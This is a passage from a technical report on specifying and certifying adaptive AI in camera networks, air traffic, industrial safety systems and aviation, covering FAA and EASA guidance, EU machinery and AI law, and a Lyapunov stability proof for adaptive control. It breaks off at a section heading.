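Suppose the track is worth 0.3 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.6 to C. B wins and pays A the second-highest bid, 0.6, so B gains 0.2 and A gains 0.3. Under this second-price rule (a Vickrey auction), a camera can't gain by misstating its valuation. Bidding too low could lose it the track without reducing the price, and bidding too high could make it pay more than the track is worth to it. The network of links is self-organizing because it grows out of local trades.

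An assessor of a camera network needs limits on how long a handover between cameras takes, how long a person can go unseen, how often the network loses a track and how often it raises a false alarm. Nobody needs to predict which camera will hold the track at a given moment.

Esterle, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *A Socio-Economic Approach to Online Vision Graph Generation and Handover*, introduced the market. A year later, Esterle, Rinner and colleagues (2012), in *Improved Adaptivity and Robustness in Decentralised Multi-Camera Networks*, allowed for the fact that real messages and handovers take time. Let *w* be the width of the strip that two cameras both see, *v* the person's speed and *T* the time needed for the auction and for the new camera to lock on. If the auction starts as the person enters the strip, a handover without a break requires

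*vT* ≤ *w*.

If two cameras' views overlap in a strip 3 m wide and handover takes one second, the cameras can pass on someone walking at 1.5 m/s. Someone sprinting at 6 m/s crosses the strip in half a second and goes untracked for another half second. A limit on handover time is therefore useful only with a stated maximum speed. If there is a gap between the views, no auction can keep a person tracked across it. A walker would spend eight seconds in a blind corridor 12 m long, and the requirement must specify whether that is acceptable.

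Learning which cameras are neighbours reduces messages but can lengthen the worst-case wait before the right camera is invited to take over a track. In one scheme that Esterle and colleagues studied, a camera always invites its strongly linked neighbours to an auction and invites the others only with a small probability. Suppose that probability is 0.1 and someone knocks a camera so that it faces a different corridor. Its new neighbour has no strong link to it yet, so there is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that the neighbour leaves it out of 20 auctions in a row. It takes 44 auctions to bring the chance below 1 per cent. A limit on lost tracks therefore has to cover the period just after a change, when the learned links are wrong.

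The more cameras a surveillance system has, the more false alarms it raises. If each of 200 cameras raises one a day, the guards get one about every seven minutes and will presumably stop checking them.

### Air traffic: separation and the target level of safety

A separation minimum is the smallest distance that controllers may allow between two aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on an AI-enabled simulation of UK en route airspace, gives the minimum there as 5 NM horizontally or 10 flight levels (1,000 feet) vertically. Aircraft lose separation only when both distances are too small, so one may cross directly above another if it is high enough.

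Groskreutz and Muñoz Dominguez used a model that divides the minimum into parts. It starts with a forbidden zone around the aircraft, adds an allowance for uncertain position, and then adds the distance flown while the controller, the pilot and the aircraft respond. Part of the uncertainty comes from the wait between updates. If one aircraft accelerates at a fifth of *g* while the other slows down at the same rate, then after *T* seconds the distance between them differs from the prediction by

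2 × ½ × 0.2*g* × *T*² = 1.962*T*² metres.

That is 2 m after one second, 49 m after five and 441 m after 15. However, the separation minima predate models like this one. Groskreutz and Muñoz Dominguez found that the basis for the "overwhelming majority" of the minima is not very well documented, and that the minima seem to have developed from what worked and what authorities would accept.

*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a paper on coordinating aircraft trajectories, uses a margin to turn a limit on position error into a limit on the chance of losing separation. Suppose aircraft must stay at least 5 NM apart, and a planner keeps them at least 5.5 NM apart on the display. They can lose horizontal separation only if the error in their relative position exceeds 0.5 NM, so the chance of losing it is no greater than the chance of such an error. This holds however the errors are distributed and however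 the planner arrived at its route. But someone still has to show that errors above 0.5 NM are rare enough, and the planner has to keep to the margin.

The target level of safety is the highest accident rate that authorities will accept for an operation. For collisions en route, a common figure is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each of three dimensions (along the track, across it and vertically). In a region with ten million flight hours a year, that allows 0.05 accidents a year in each dimension. By convention, a collision between two aircraft counts as two accidents, so the target allows one collision every 40 years in each dimension.

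The target applies to the whole operation and no single component can meet it, which is why Blom and colleagues call safety in air transport an emergent property. Engineers have to divide the target up. If a display fault leads to an accident once in every thousand occurrences, and its share of the target is 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour, then the fault may occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. The factor of a thousand depends on how often pilots and controllers catch the fault, which a new automated aid can change.

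### Assurance levels in the air and on the ground

For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. The limit is once in 10⁷ hours for hazardous failures and once in 10⁵ for major ones. Software that could cause these three kinds of failure gets design assurance level (DAL) A, B or C respectively. Level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects, and level E is for software whose failure would have none.

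The software's level determines only what evidence the developer must produce. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, a developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. The failure rates apply to aircraft functions, and nobody has measured whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

DO-278A, which covers ground-based air traffic systems, has six assurance levels, and European providers also use four software assurance levels (SWALs). Level 1 is the strictest in both. The SWAL depends on how bad the outcome could be and how likely a software failure is to lead to it, since a controller or pilot may step in first. EASA adjusts its machine-learning objectives to the level of risk and decides separately which levels may use learned components.

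The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that this guidance expects tests across typical input ranges, which are hard to define for a system with very large or shifting inputs. It mentions an alternative in which the applicant shows that the software has certain properties, rather than that the developers followed certain steps. A limit on outputs fits that approach well. For instance, a conflict-resolution aid might have to choose from an approved list of heading, level and speed changes, and a small program could check each proposal against the list.

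### Why a controller has to see it coming

An air traffic controller plans several minutes ahead and clears each aircraft on the assumption that the others will do as expected. An automated aid can upset that plan if it gives advice the controller did not foresee, even when the advice is sound. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany, and the controller told one to descend. Seconds later, its on-board collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed the controller. The other aircraft's system issued an instruction to descend, and its crew obeyed. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

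The two on-board systems worked as designed and neither learned, but the controller's display did not show what they were advising. Blom and colleagues list the accident among those that can arise when the people and systems involved have different pictures of the situation and none of them can detect the difference. So an aid that its designers can fully predict can still surprise its users, and an adaptive aid gives them more to keep up with. For example, if the aid learns overnight to put heavy aircraft last in the landing sequence, a controller relying on the previous day's experience will expect the wrong order.

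Testers could roughly measure how well controllers anticipate the aid's advice. They could pause recorded traffic, ask qualified controllers what the aid will propose next, and count how often the controllers are right. They could also count how often the aid reverses its advice when the traffic has not changed. Neither count measures whether the advice is good, since an aid that always proposed the same turn would score well on both.

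### Industry: failure bands and deadlines

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). If a plant needs the function no more than once a year, as with an emergency valve, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed. If the function is needed more often or runs continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

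| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner can accept one rupture every 2,000 years. The relief system can then fail at most once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

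Response time needs its own limit. Engineers call a deadline hard if missing it even once counts as a failure. If a machine takes 0.15 seconds to stop after a hand breaks a light beam, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.3 m in that time. The beam must therefore be at least 0.3 m from the blade, plus an allowance for reaching past it. If a learning component added to the stopping function usually takes 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 100, the beam has to move back another 0.2 m, because the distance must allow for the slowest response, however fast the average is.

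### What the industrial standards make of AI

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers cannot calculate its failure rate from component data as they do for a valve. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, grades development techniques instead. Its table on software architecture includes two techniques relevant to adaptive and self-organizing systems: artificial intelligence used for fault correction, and dynamic reconfiguration, which means changing the system's structure while it runs. The table makes no recommendation for or against either technique at SIL 1, and lists both as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

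A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement, so this is not a ban on AI. The first entry covers only AI that corrects faults, not every use of a trained model. The second could apply to the factory cell, but only if reassigning jobs is part of a safety function. A designer can avoid this by having a separate, fixed controller stop all motion when someone opens the gate, and allowing only production jobs to be reassigned.

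ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies the cases that the older table leaves out, first by what the AI does. The AI may make decisions within a safety function, support one without deciding anything, or serve only as a development tool. It may also sit outside the safety function and still affect it, or be so well isolated that it cannot. The pressure vessel shows how an outside component can affect safety. If an AI optimiser runs the process closer to its limits, so that dangerous pressure occurs every year instead of every ten years, the unchanged relief system allows a rupture every 200 years.

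The report then classifies the technology by how well developers can assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. They are not enough for class II, but developers can still identify the properties the AI needs and methods for achieving them. For class III, developers cannot do that. An online learner with no bounds on what it may learn would probably belong in class III.

A technical report only describes and advises. The newer ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, so an assessor can check a developer's work against its requirements. The SIL bands are still those of IEC 61508.

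### A plant can stop and an aircraft cannot

Most industrial safety functions end in a safe state, such as motors off or a valve closed, which makes adaptation much easier to accept. If the robots in the factory cell cannot work out how to reassign jobs, they can stand still until an engineer arrives, and the factory loses only production. Some systems, though, need more than a shutdown to be safe. A crane's brakes must hold when the power fails, and some reactors need cooling long after the reaction has stopped.

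Neither an aircraft in flight nor the airspace around it has such a state. *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (2008) examines what happens when surveillance fails while the aircraft keep moving. The paper draws a circle around each aircraft, generally 2.5 NM in radius en route, so that two circles just touch at the 5 NM minimum separation. After the failure, the circles grow as positions become less certain, until backup radar or pilots' radio reports limit their growth. Safety then depends on whether controllers can move the aircraft apart before the circles overlap.

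If two aircraft are 8 NM apart and each circle grows by 0.5 NM a minute, the controller has three minutes. If better surveillance had already allowed the aircraft to fly 6 NM apart, the controller would have only one. An improvement that lets aircraft fly closer together therefore leaves the controller less time when it fails, which is a problem for anyone who justifies an adaptive tracker by the extra capacity it brings. Unlike a plant's requirement, which can end with "or stop", the requirement for air traffic has to state what service continues, at what quality and for how long.

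### From vague wording to testable wording

Each requirement below is written first as a customer might put it, then in a form a tester could use. The figures are illustrative. The requirements don't fix which camera holds the track, how the aid ranks its options or which robot drills, so the system can still adapt within the limits.

| Domain | Vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The cameras shall track people reliably. | For one person moving at up to 3 metres per second within the mapped area, with any one camera out of service, no more than 1 handover in 1,000 shall leave the person untracked for over 2 seconds. The network shall raise no more than two false alarms a day. |
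| Air traffic | The aid shall give controllers predictable advice. | With up to 20 aircraft in the sector, the aid shall respond within 2 seconds and propose only changes on the approved list. Each proposal shall keep aircraft at least 5.5 NM apart on the display, or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The aid shall not reverse a proposal within 60 seconds unless an aircraft has left its cleared path or a controller has issued a new clearance. |
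| Industry | The cell shall reorganize safely after a fault. | When any one tool fails, all robots shall stop within 0.3 seconds. They shall restart only in an arrangement that meets the approved conditions, and shall stay stopped if they find none within 30 seconds. The stopping function shall have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (SIL 3). |

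## Deciding how much adaptation to allow under current rules

An applicant who wants AI in a safety-critical system can handle change in four ways. Collins Aerospace could freeze its cruise adviser at approval, or retrain it on the ground and freeze each new version before issuing it. It could let the network correct itself in flight within fixed limits, for example by scaling its fuel estimates up or down by at most 5 per cent as the engines age. Or it could let the network learn from every flight, with no limit on how much it can change.

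In December 2026, aviation authorities offered a practical certification route only for frozen models and reissued versions in less critical functions. European machinery law also provides for machines whose behaviour evolves.

| | US aircraft (FAA) | European aviation (EASA's 2024 guidance) | EU machinery (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Accepted project by project, starting with minor functions | Accepted below set assurance levels | Accepted |
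| Reissued versions | Each version needs assurance | Each change needs an impact analysis | A change that affects safety may need a new assessment |
| Bounded adaptation in operation | No accepted method | Not covered | Possible, with outside assessment if machine learning performs a safety function |
| Free online learning | Research topic | Not covered | Ruled out, because the machine must keep to a defined task and space |

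### The FAA's line between learned and learning AI

The FAA calls a model "learned" if it stays fixed during operation and "learning" if it continues to change. It avoided the more common terms "offline" and "online" because they might suggest an Internet connection. The distinction depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm or the algorithm adapts in the field. A model that adapts in the field therefore counts as learning even if its adaptation is tightly bounded.

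The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. They require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. They don't prescribe a technology. But there is no agreement on what evidence would show this for a learned system. Besides the broken links between requirements and weights, the FAA points to a problem with failure analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can go wrong. They may be unable to identify a trained network's anomalous behaviour. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, along with further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

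The FAA treats the assurance of systems that learn in operation as a research topic. It warns that such a system could learn something false, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than the version engineers assessed. It says new regulations may be needed, perhaps requiring active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification could detect a system's drift over months, but it would offer little protection when a flight controller's gain can double within a minute.

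Developers can still gain experience with learning systems where less is at stake. The FAA proposes starting with experimental aircraft and small drones, because society accepts more risk from them than from scheduled passenger flights. On a small drone, even software that could cause a loss of control might need only level D assurance.

A tool outside the aircraft can also learn. The FAA describes maintenance software that compares a component with a computer model of it and signals the need for repairs when the two diverge. The agency sees particular value in letting such software learn over time. In its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA proposed that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An applicant could therefore let a ground tool learn continually if engineers check each result before using it on an aircraft.

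### What the FAA approved for Collins

The FAA settles new questions about evidence through issue papers, which record its agreements with an applicant on one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe this process for the cruise adviser. Collins deliberately chose the function as a low-risk trial, at level D, and sent the FAA a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules.

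The result was an approved issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. It approves a method of showing compliance, which is a step short of certifying a product. The precedent is also narrow, because the FAA accepted data and test results in place of full traceability for a small, frozen network that imitates a known algorithm and gives advice the pilot can ignore.

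Airborne collision avoidance provides an older precedent for freezing the product of machine learning. The FAA notes that the latest standards, known as ACAS X, replaced logic designed around specific scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The avionics look up the results in fixed tables, so the system does not learn in flight.

Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might come within 12 months, for systems that warn of runway overruns and then for systems that detect other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Both were forecasts, so neither shows that EASA has certified a traffic-detection system. Such a system would also be harder to certify than the cruise adviser because, like a network that recognises runways, it has no existing algorithm to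 supply reference answers.

### EASA's two scales

In Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), EASA grades an application by how much authority it gives the AI and, separately, by its assurance level. At AI level 1, the system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts. At level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Issue 02 does not cover level 3, in which the system has full authority.

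The assurance level imposes the tighter restriction. A system that only gives advice is still unacceptable if wrong advice could lead to a hazardous failure. EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer) only below certain assurance levels. It set lower limits for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. The draft industry standard ED-324, discussed below, has different limits.

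| Highest level accepted | Aircraft (DAL) | Air traffic services (SWAL) | Ground systems under DO-278A (AL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02, supervised | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 02, unsupervised | D | 4 | 5 |
| Draft ED-324, supervised | C | 2 | 3 |

EASA set these limits because nobody yet had an accepted way to meet some of its objectives at the highest levels. One objective asks for a bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data than it did in development. A simple bound of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a model makes errors on a share *e* of *n* independent test cases, then with confidence 1 − *δ* its true error rate is at most

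*e* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Suppose the cruise adviser gives a poor recommendation in 0.5 per cent of 10,000 test cases. At 99 per cent confidence, the added term is 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate is at most about 2 per cent. That may be good enough for optional altitude advice, but critical functions need much lower failure rates. Other methods give tighter bounds when errors are rare.

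This calculation assumes that the model in service is the one engineers tested, which stops being true once the model learns online. It also assumes that conditions in service match those the test cases came from, which can stop being true even if the model is frozen.

Conventional aircraft design sometimes allows a lower assurance level for one item because an independent item backs it up. EASA's Issue 02 does not allow this reduction for items inside the part of the system that contains the AI. An applicant therefore cannot get around the limits by adding a second component beside a level B network and reclassifying the network as level C.

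The other objectives cover the training process. EASA calls the approach "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in how a model learned, until there is adequate confidence that it meets its requirements and copes with new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to document how they got from raw data to the delivered model and check that converting it to run on aircraft hardware has not degraded it. The process ends with a static model under configuration control. Each time a model updated itself, it would start a new training run outside the environment where developers can apply those checks.

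### From guidance towards European rules

EASA applies Issue 02 to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, which serve much the same purpose as the FAA's issue papers. Issue 02 is not law. EASA first proposed general rules on 10 November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the NPA as a generic framework that a second proposal, to follow in 2026, would bring into the regulations for each aviation domain.

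The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments closed in March and that EASA had still not responded in September. The second proposal had not yet come out either, so applicants in autumn 2026 were still negotiating on the basis of guidance.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties according to their effects; symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge; and level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

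Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, but the learning can be finished before a system enters service. A developer can let a program practise a million landings in a simulator, freeze it and install the frozen version. The addition of reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself create a route for models that keep learning in service, and EASA's announcement does not mention one.

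*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that EASA proposes two substitutes for continuous human monitoring at level 3. These are remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system does the monitoring. The post also reports EASA's view that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning or reasoning system, so the aim should be to bound and manage the uncertainty. Bounded adaptation would fit that aim well, but an applicant would still need an accepted way to show that the bounds hold.

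### The industry standard still in draft

Authorities issue guidance on what they want applicants to show, and an industry standard usually supplies an agreed way to show it. A joint committee formed in 2019 is writing a single standard for machine learning in aviation, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the first issue covers only non-adaptive models that developers have trained offline by supervised learning. Applicants cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis calls for an assurance level more stringent than DAL C, SWAL 2 or AL 3.

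The committee reasons that a deployed model is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That holds for a frozen model, but a model that keeps learning could change from one state to the other between two flights.

The draft would allow air traffic software at SWAL 2, which EASA would not initially accept under Issue 02. An air traffic provider could therefore fully comply with the finished standard and still need EASA to relax its limit.

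The first committee ballot brought about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026 but missed that date. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The committee plans a second issue covering more techniques, but its published programme gives no date for adaptive models.

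### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers adaptation under the name "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a safety component has such behaviour and uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer must have it assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in. Manufacturers of many other machines may assess conformity themselves.

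The regulation also sets design requirements for control systems that evolve and operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep that data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

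The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when it goes on sale. This requirement comes closest of any of these rules to accepting bounded adaptation, because it lets the machine change as long as the manufacturer says in advance where the change could lead.

The factory cell that reassigns its robots' jobs would not need the outside assessment that is compulsory for learned safety functions if its reorganizing layer used no machine learning and a separate, fixed controller stopped the cell when the gate opened. Its manufacturer would still have to consider the limits on task and space, because reassigning drilling from one robot to another changes where a moving drill may be. Outside assessment would become compulsory if the manufacturer later replaced the fixed gate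 controller with a network that learned which movements were harmless.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". In ordinary language a frozen network does not evolve, but a cautious assessor might still count it as self-evolving because it acquired its behaviour through machine learning. Freezing the model may therefore not avoid the assessment, so a manufacturer would be wise to settle the question with a notified body before choosing a design.

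### High-risk systems and feedback loops

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. As enacted, this category includes AI that serves as a safety component of a product, if EU product law already requires an outside assessment of that product. It also includes listed uses, such as remote biometric identification and safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A camera network that matches faces to a database would be a clear candidate, but one that follows a person in a red coat from camera to camera without identifying them might not be. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

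Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must set up risk management that covers the system's whole life, control data quality, prepare technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. In civil aviation, these requirements apply through EASA's rules rather than directly under the EU AI Act.

One duty in the Act applies only to systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations.

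Suppose intruders are equally common at the north and south fences of a site, and a system divides ten patrols between them in proportion to recorded intrusions. By chance, the first month's record shows six intrusions in the north and four in the south, so the system sends six patrols north and four south. If every patrol catches the same number of intruders on average, the next record will again show about 60 per cent in the north. The new data appear to confirm the split, but they reflect where the system sent its patrols. A remedy is to send some patrols at random and learn only from what those find.

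The same problem affects an intruder detector that retrains on alarms that guards have checked. It learns about its false alarms but not about the intruders it missed. A frozen detector also misses intruders, but one that retrains can learn to treat them as harmless because they raised no alarm.

The dates for these duties have been moving. In late 2025 the European Commission stated that most provisions on high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In November 2025 it also proposed postponing them, to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. A provider should check the consolidated text of the Act before planning around these dates.

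### What freezing costs

Freezing a system ensures that the test evidence still applies to the version in service. But the frozen system reflects only what its developers knew when they froze it, while engines age, traffic changes and intruders buy new drones. EASA's 2026 paper lists both changes in operating context and model updates as things AI systems may be sensitive to, so neither freezing a system nor updating it is safe by default.

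Under the FAA's approach to learned AI, the developer has to consider, at the first approval, the range of conditions the product will meet throughout its life. If conditions later move outside that range, the operator and manufacturer handle the change through the same continued-safety programme that covers conventional equipment. Planning ahead in this way is reasonable for a sensor that ages predictably, but it is harder for an airliner that may fly for 25 years in traffic nobody can yet describe.

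Releasing new versions reduces the problem but leaves a delay. If retraining and assurance take six months and a new version is released once a year, the model's newest data are six months old on the day of release and 18 months old just before the next one. More frequent releases help only until assurance takes up all the time between them, and the data are always at least six months old.

Adaptation in operation removes the delay, but it can respond to the wrong cause. Suppose the toy flight controller, with its gain *θ* at 1, measures only half the response that the pilot commanded. Damage may have halved the control surface's effect, or the sensor may be reading half the true value. The controller receives identical measurements in both cases. This is how the aircraft actually responds, as a percentage of the command, once the gain has settled:

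| Controller | Surface damaged | Sensor faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at *θ* = 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Bounded, *θ* at most 1.3 | 65% | 130% |
| Free to adapt | 100% | 200% |

The free controller recovers completely from the damage but dangerously over-responds to the sensor fault, while the frozen controller does neither. The bound limits the harm from a false reading but gives up most of the recovery. Choosing a better bound depends on facts outside the controller, such as how often each fault occurs and how much over-response the aircraft can survive. A second, independent sensor would help more than any choice of bound, because its readings could make it possible to distinguish damage from a sensor fault.

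An applicant who needs some of this flexibility now can approximate it with frozen parts. Engineers could approve one set of gains for a healthy aircraft and another for one with a damaged surface, then use a fixed rule to switch between them. This is a form of gain scheduling, which Wilkinson and colleagues do not count as adaptation. The developer still has to verify the switching rule, including what happens if it switches repeatedly or chooses wrongly, and this method does not help with unforeseen damage. When a system must learn in operation, the usual proposal is to add a verified monitor and a backup. ASTM F3269 offers a standard approach for this.

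### Credit for making flight safer

Certification analyses have traditionally covered the effects of a component's failure but given no credit for accidents the component prevents. If an adaptive controller would save ten damaged aircraft for every one it lost through its own faults, the analysis would count only the lost aircraft.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes in Issue 03 to recognise a "net safety benefit". An AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one, subject to a minimum level and an EASA governance board's decision. Issue 02 allows no such reduction for items containing AI. If supervised learning remained limited to level C, a function now at level B could drop to C and become eligible to use it.

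Demonstrating the benefit may be the hardest part. The runway alerting system described earlier looked far less useful once analysts simulated the people using it. EASA also proposes to let applicants gather evidence in "shadow operations", where the system runs on real data. This can show what the system would have advised, but not fully how pilots would have behaved once they relied on the advice. If the system learns, a benefit measured one month may also not apply the next, because the system may have changed.

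The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Adaptive flight control has perhaps the strongest claim to a net benefit, since it could save an aircraft that a fixed controller would lose. But a controller with that much authority would not qualify for the credit, because a fault in it could also destroy a healthy aircraft.

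## Proving that an adaptive controller stays stable

Wilkinson and colleagues found that nobody can test an adaptive controller at every value its parameters might take. A mathematical proof can cover all those values at once, as long as the aircraft obeys the equations the proof starts from. Since the 1960s, control engineers have proved stability for a family of designs called model-reference adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its gains until the aircraft responds like a model chosen by the designer.

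### Copying a reference model

Control engineers call the thing they want to control the plant. Suppose it is an aircraft whose pitch rate *x* follows

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bu*,

where *u* is the deflection of the control surface. The number *a* describes how the aircraft behaves when left alone, and *b* how effective the surface is. Let both be 1. With the surface held still, any small pitch rate then grows by a factor of 2.7 every second, so the aircraft cannot fly without a controller. The designer doesn't know *a* or *b*, only that *b* is positive.

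The reference model describes how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's command *r*:

d*x*ₘ/d*t* = −2*x*ₘ + 2*r*.

If the pilot suddenly commands a new pitch rate, the model covers 95 per cent of the change in a second and a half. The controller tries to achieve the same by setting *u* = *θx* + *kr*, with two adjustable gains, *θ* and *k*. The aircraft then follows

d*x*/d*t* = (1 + *θ*)*x* + *kr*,

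which matches the model exactly if *θ* = −3 and *k* = 2. The controller has to find its way towards these values. It compares the aircraft with the model, takes the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ, and changes its gains at the rates

d*θ*/d*t* = −*γex* and d*k*/d*t* = −*γer*,

where *γ* sets the speed of adaptation. If the aircraft is pitching up faster than the model, both *x* and *e* are positive, so *θ* falls and the controller pushes the nose down harder.

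### The proof

Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives

d*e*/d*t* = −2*e* + (*θ* + 3)*x* + (*k* − 2)*r*.

The first term makes the error die away. The other two come from the wrong gains and could make it grow. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a positive measure of error that never increases as the system runs. This one combines the tracking error with the errors in the two gains:

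*V* = ½*e*² + [(*θ* + 3)² + (*k* − 2)²] / 2*γ*.

Its rate of change is *e* times d*e*/d*t*, plus (*θ* + 3)/*γ* times d*θ*/d*t*, plus (*k* − 2)/*γ* times d*k*/d*t*. Putting in the equations above gives

d*V*/d*t* = −2*e*² + (*θ* + 3)*ex* + (*k* − 2)*er* − (*θ* + 3)*ex* − (*k* − 2)*er* = −2*e*².

The designer chose those rules for changing the gains so that the four terms containing the unknown gain errors cancel in pairs. Since *V* never increases, the error and the gains stay bounded. If the pilot's command is bounded, so is the model's output, and therefore so is *x*.

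The error also tends to zero. *V* starts at some finite value and cannot fall below zero, so the total of 2*e*² over all time is finite. An error that kept returning to some fixed size could keep that total finite only by making ever shorter and sharper spikes. It can't do that, because all the terms in d*e*/d*t* are bounded. (The general form of this step is Barbalat's lemma.)

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) explains why, from the mid-1960s, designers chose the Lyapunov function first and derived the rule for adjusting the controller's gains from it. In the late 1950s, engineers had used the "MIT rule", which moves each gain in whatever direction reduces the squared error. That rule can cause instability when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gain.

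The proof extends to plants with many variables if some set of fixed gains makes the plant match the model, the controller measures every variable, and the designer knows the sign of the control's effect. The small example meets these conditions automatically. If a mechanic crossed the control cables and *b* became −1, the same rules would drive the gains away from their ideal values. When the controller measures only some of the variables, similarly simple rules still work if the plant responds to the control with no more lag than a first-order system. Other plants need more complicated rules.

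### What the proof leaves open

The error can go to zero while the gains are still wrong. Suppose the pilot holds *r* at 1 and the aircraft settles at *x* = 1. This requires only that *θ* + *k* = −1, which is true of the ideal gains but also of *θ* = −2 and *k* = 1. With the latter gains, the aircraft holds a steady command perfectly but responds to a new one at half the intended speed. The gains are guaranteed to converge to their ideal values only if the commands vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. A controller could add this variation by wiggling the control surfaces, but passengers might find the motion uncomfortable.

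The proof also places only a weak limit on the error during adaptation. If both gains start at zero and *γ* = 1, then *V* starts at 6.5. This guarantees that the error never exceeds √13, or about 3.6, which is more than three times the command of 1. The error can exceed 0.5 for at most 13 seconds in total, but those seconds could come at any time, including after an hour of smooth flight. We can calculate these figures only because the example specifies the ideal gains. The theorem does not guarantee the requirement suggested earlier, that the response be within 5 per cent of the command from three seconds after damage.

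The equations also describe continuous change, but a flight computer works in steps. In continuous time, the toy controller from the first section would obey d*θ*/d*t* = *γr*(*r* − *bθr*), and its gain would converge for every positive *γ* and every steady command except zero. The stepped version diverged when the commands reached 3. So after proving the equations stable, engineers must also show that the program is stable. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first full stability proofs for discrete-time adaptive controllers to the end of the 1970s, and even those assumed ideal conditions.

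The most damaging assumption was that the designer knows the form of the plant's equations and lacks only the parameter values. In real aircraft, actuators lag, structures bend and sensors err in ways the equations may not capture.

### The Rohrs counterexample

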